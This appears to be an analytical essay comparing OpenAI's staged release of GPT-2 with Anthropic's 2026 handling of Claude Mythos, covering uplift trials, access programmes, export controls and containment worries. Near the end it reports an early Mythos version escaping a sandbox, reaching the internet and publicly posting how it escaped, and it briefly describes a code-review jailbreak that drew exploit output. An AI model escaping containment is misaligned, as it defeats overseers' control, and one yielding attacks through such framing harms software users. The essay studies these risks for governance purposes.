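Being able to answer questions about biology may be very different from being able to do laboratory work. Someone who knows every step of a procedure can still ruin it by contaminating a sample. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models, and had them attempt basic virology tasks in a laboratory over several weeks.

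AI made no significant difference to the main result, whether participants completed the core set of tasks. About four people in the group with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with about five in the group without it (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues also found no significant difference on any single task, although the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five.

This trial is some of the best evidence available on the question, because it measures what people did and has a proper comparison group. It gives good reason to doubt that an AI model with a high score on a biology test can turn a novice into a capable laboratory worker. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, chance could still have explained the difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled the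 tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of more than two and a half times.

The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who would make fewer of the practical mistakes that caused the novices to fail and might gain more from advice. It did not cover later models either. Participants used the models available in mid-2025, and by the end of 2026 AI systems had become far more capable. Such a trial needs repeating with each generation of models, but developers release new ones every few months, and a trial takes longer than that to plan, run and analyse.

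### What GPT-2 had proved

As developers wrote these procedures, they also disagreed about what to learn from 2019. In March 2025, OpenAI linked its handling of GPT-2 to its earlier belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump, and described that approach as "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expected gradual progress, in which the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", and called this practice iterative deployment.

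Brundage rejected this account of OpenAI's motives and also objected to the contrast. In posts on X that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment". He said the model had been "released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step", and recalled that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

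The record mostly supports Brundage, although OpenAI worked out the incremental schedule as it went. OpenAI's version also has some support, since some defenders of the delay had valued it as practice for more dangerous systems. But people may want that practice even if they expect AI to improve gradually rather than in a sudden jump.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Brundage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, since nobody knew in advance what such a model would do in public. He quoted a different version of the passage, in which OpenAI had treated its systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". "Disproportionate" implies a mistake more clearly than "outsized", so OpenAI may have softened the text after publishing it.

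OpenAI could stop before releasing the next size of GPT-2, but it could not recall any size it had published. Mowshowitz was therefore wrong to think that OpenAI had tested GPT-2 "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", which he thought was the purpose of iterative deployment. He makes a better distinction elsewhere in the same essay, between open and closed iterative deployment. A developer that keeps the weights can reasonably move faster because it can reverse a bad decision. By this standard, GPT-2 was a cautious case of open deployment, the riskier kind, and the service OpenAI built around GPT-3 was the first real example of closed deployment.

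Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little between them. If a new model differs greatly from the last, experience with the old one is a poor guide to it, a problem Anthropic faced a year later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, gave the model's hacking skills as the main reason. Without human help, Mythos could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic wanted people who defend software to have these abilities first.

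Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's misuse thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic thought the risk of a catastrophe from these would have remained low even with a general release, though it was substantially uncertain about new kinds of weapon. So in its most important release decision up to that time, Anthropic relied on a judgement about one particular model, as OpenAI had in 2019, though the two companies differed in how much evidence they had.

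For GPT-2, OpenAI had offered a list of possible misuses and some informal observations, while Anthropic could cite flaws that Mythos had found and working attacks it had written. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which compares the two cases, describes a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an affected machine crash it. In the video software FFmpeg, Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times. On a test with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

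Most of these figures came from Anthropic, which had an interest in an impressive launch. The Decoder also cites maintainers of Linux and the widely used program curl, who had noticed a sudden change in bug reports produced with AI. Their experience supports the general trend but not the claims about Mythos in particular, because outsiders could not yet use it. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This evidence supports less than the headlines suggested, but it is much stronger than what OpenAI had for its fears about GPT-2.

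### Who received it

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (*Project Glasswing*). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a successful attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

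In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested almost exactly this kind of sharing within a vetted group. The idea suited Mythos much better than GPT-2, because each partner could fix its own software and send the update to every customer.

The 2018 report had also raised the concern that such a group would add to the advantages of large companies. Several of Anthropic's launch partners are among the richest companies in the world, and some sell security products or compete with one another in AI. Smaller firms benefit when a supplier fixes shared software, but they cannot use the model to examine their own. Anthropic's grants to open-source projects only partly solve this problem, and the company alone decided whom to invite.

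| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main fear | Fake news, impersonation, abuse, spam and phishing | Attacks on software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Samples of text and informal trials | Thousands of reported flaws, with working attacks for some |
| First recipients | A few journalists, later four research partners | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
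| Use they could make of it | Study the model | Repair their own software |
| Time to a general release | Nearly nine months | Nine weeks, with safeguards |
| What the public received | The full weights | Access through Anthropic's servers |
| Equivalents from others | A public copy after 189 days | Rivals' models close behind within months |

### Nine weeks later

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class that anyone could use. Its announcement warned that without safeguards people could misuse such a model for cyberattacks, among other things. Anthropic therefore added classifiers, automatic filters that block risky requests or send them to a weaker model. Vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Anthropic has kept the two versions separate since then. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current Fable and Mythos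 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that only vetted security teams and biologists can get Mythos.

The meaning of staged release had changed by 2026. In 2019 OpenAI released successively larger models to everyone, while in 2026 Anthropic varied access to a single model by user. Anthropic's method is easier to reverse and withholds much less from ordinary users, who don't need the ability to attack web browsers.

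As in 2019, news organisations simplified the story. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) said that Anthropic had released a public version within three months of considering no existing safeguards sufficient. In a photo caption, Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) said that the company had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release", almost the same words that reporters had used about GPT-2. The Decoder presented that phrase as a declaration by OpenAI, but OpenAI made no such declaration.

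Sceptics drew the parallel too. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the same people had been doing this for seven years, and summarised their method as "Scare, hype, release." Some of the people were the same, as Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also compared the launch to OpenAI's early methods, but said the caution might be justified. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, agreed that such warnings create publicity but wrote that "in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

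Marcus took the release of Fable 5, and the absence of any disaster in the meantime, as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. This argument is stronger for GPT-2, because Anthropic never gave the public an unrestricted Mythos. Two months without a disaster could therefore mean either that the model was less dangerous than advertised or that keeping it from attackers had worked. Marcus was right that Anthropic benefits commercially from its own warnings, but that doesn't make them false, and the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were real.

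Competitors again caught up quickly, this time because several laboratories were pursuing the same abilities. In 2019 two graduates had rebuilt GPT-2 from its published paper, but nobody could do the same with Mythos, because Anthropic did not publish its method and training such a model costs far more. If Epoch AI's estimate of seven months was about right, rivals would have drawn level by November 2026. OpenAI's announcement about Astra came four months after Mythos. In Anthropic's own comparison, by November, Mythos 5.2 scored 76 per cent on a hacking benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent, although each company had used different tasks.

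A short lead can still be valuable. Partners that had nine weeks to find and repair flaws before the general release of Fable 5 ended up safer if they made the repairs and their customers installed the updates. This benefit is easier to check than any OpenAI could claim for delaying GPT-2, because one can count the repairs.

### The government intervenes

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

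The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 look for software flaws and produce attacks. Anthropic described the technique in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything.

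Anthropic argued from marginal risk, and the argument was good if its account of the facts was right. But the episode also showed how hard it is to separate good uses from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen in 2018 that a provider would struggle to recognise malicious use, and here a defender and an attacker could make identical requests, since both begin by asking where the flaws are. Anthropic admitted that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and relied on making them narrow or hard to find and on catching people who used them.

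The government lifted most of the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked most uses of the technique but also caused more refusals of harmless requests, and had agreed to give officials earlier access to models that could affect national security. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

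In 2019 OpenAI asked governments only to monitor AI and perhaps to penalise misuse. By the summer of 2026 the US government could make a company withdraw a model within hours, using a law written for exports and without explaining its concern in detail. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that members of Congress had made three major proposals for such powers, but that none had become law by early December. One of the proposals would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

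### From misuse to control

Besides misuse, developers had begun to cite the harm a model might cause on its own as a reason for holding it back. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos widely in February 2026, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a check it had never done before. According to The Decoder, one early version in internal use broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, gained access to the internet and posted details of how it had escaped on public websites. Anthropic considered the final version its best-behaved model so far, but warned that the rare failures of such a capable model could be more serious.

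OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it had trained to work on long tasks, which it described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, even though no outsider had tried to misuse it. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and closer monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

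On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The story relies on what employees told reporters, so it is better evidence of their opinions than of what the models can do. But the employees have access to the models, and both companies have published accounts of similar failures.

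The concern had widened from misuse to accidents, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 terms. Most researchers on long-term AI risk had started with accidents, which the 2018 report had set aside. Restricting access protects much less against accidents than against misuse. Keeping GPT-2 or Mythos from the public made sense as a precaution against criminals because the developers trusted themselves and their partners, but a model that does things nobody wants is dangerous as soon as the developer's own staff run it. Employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, but Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.
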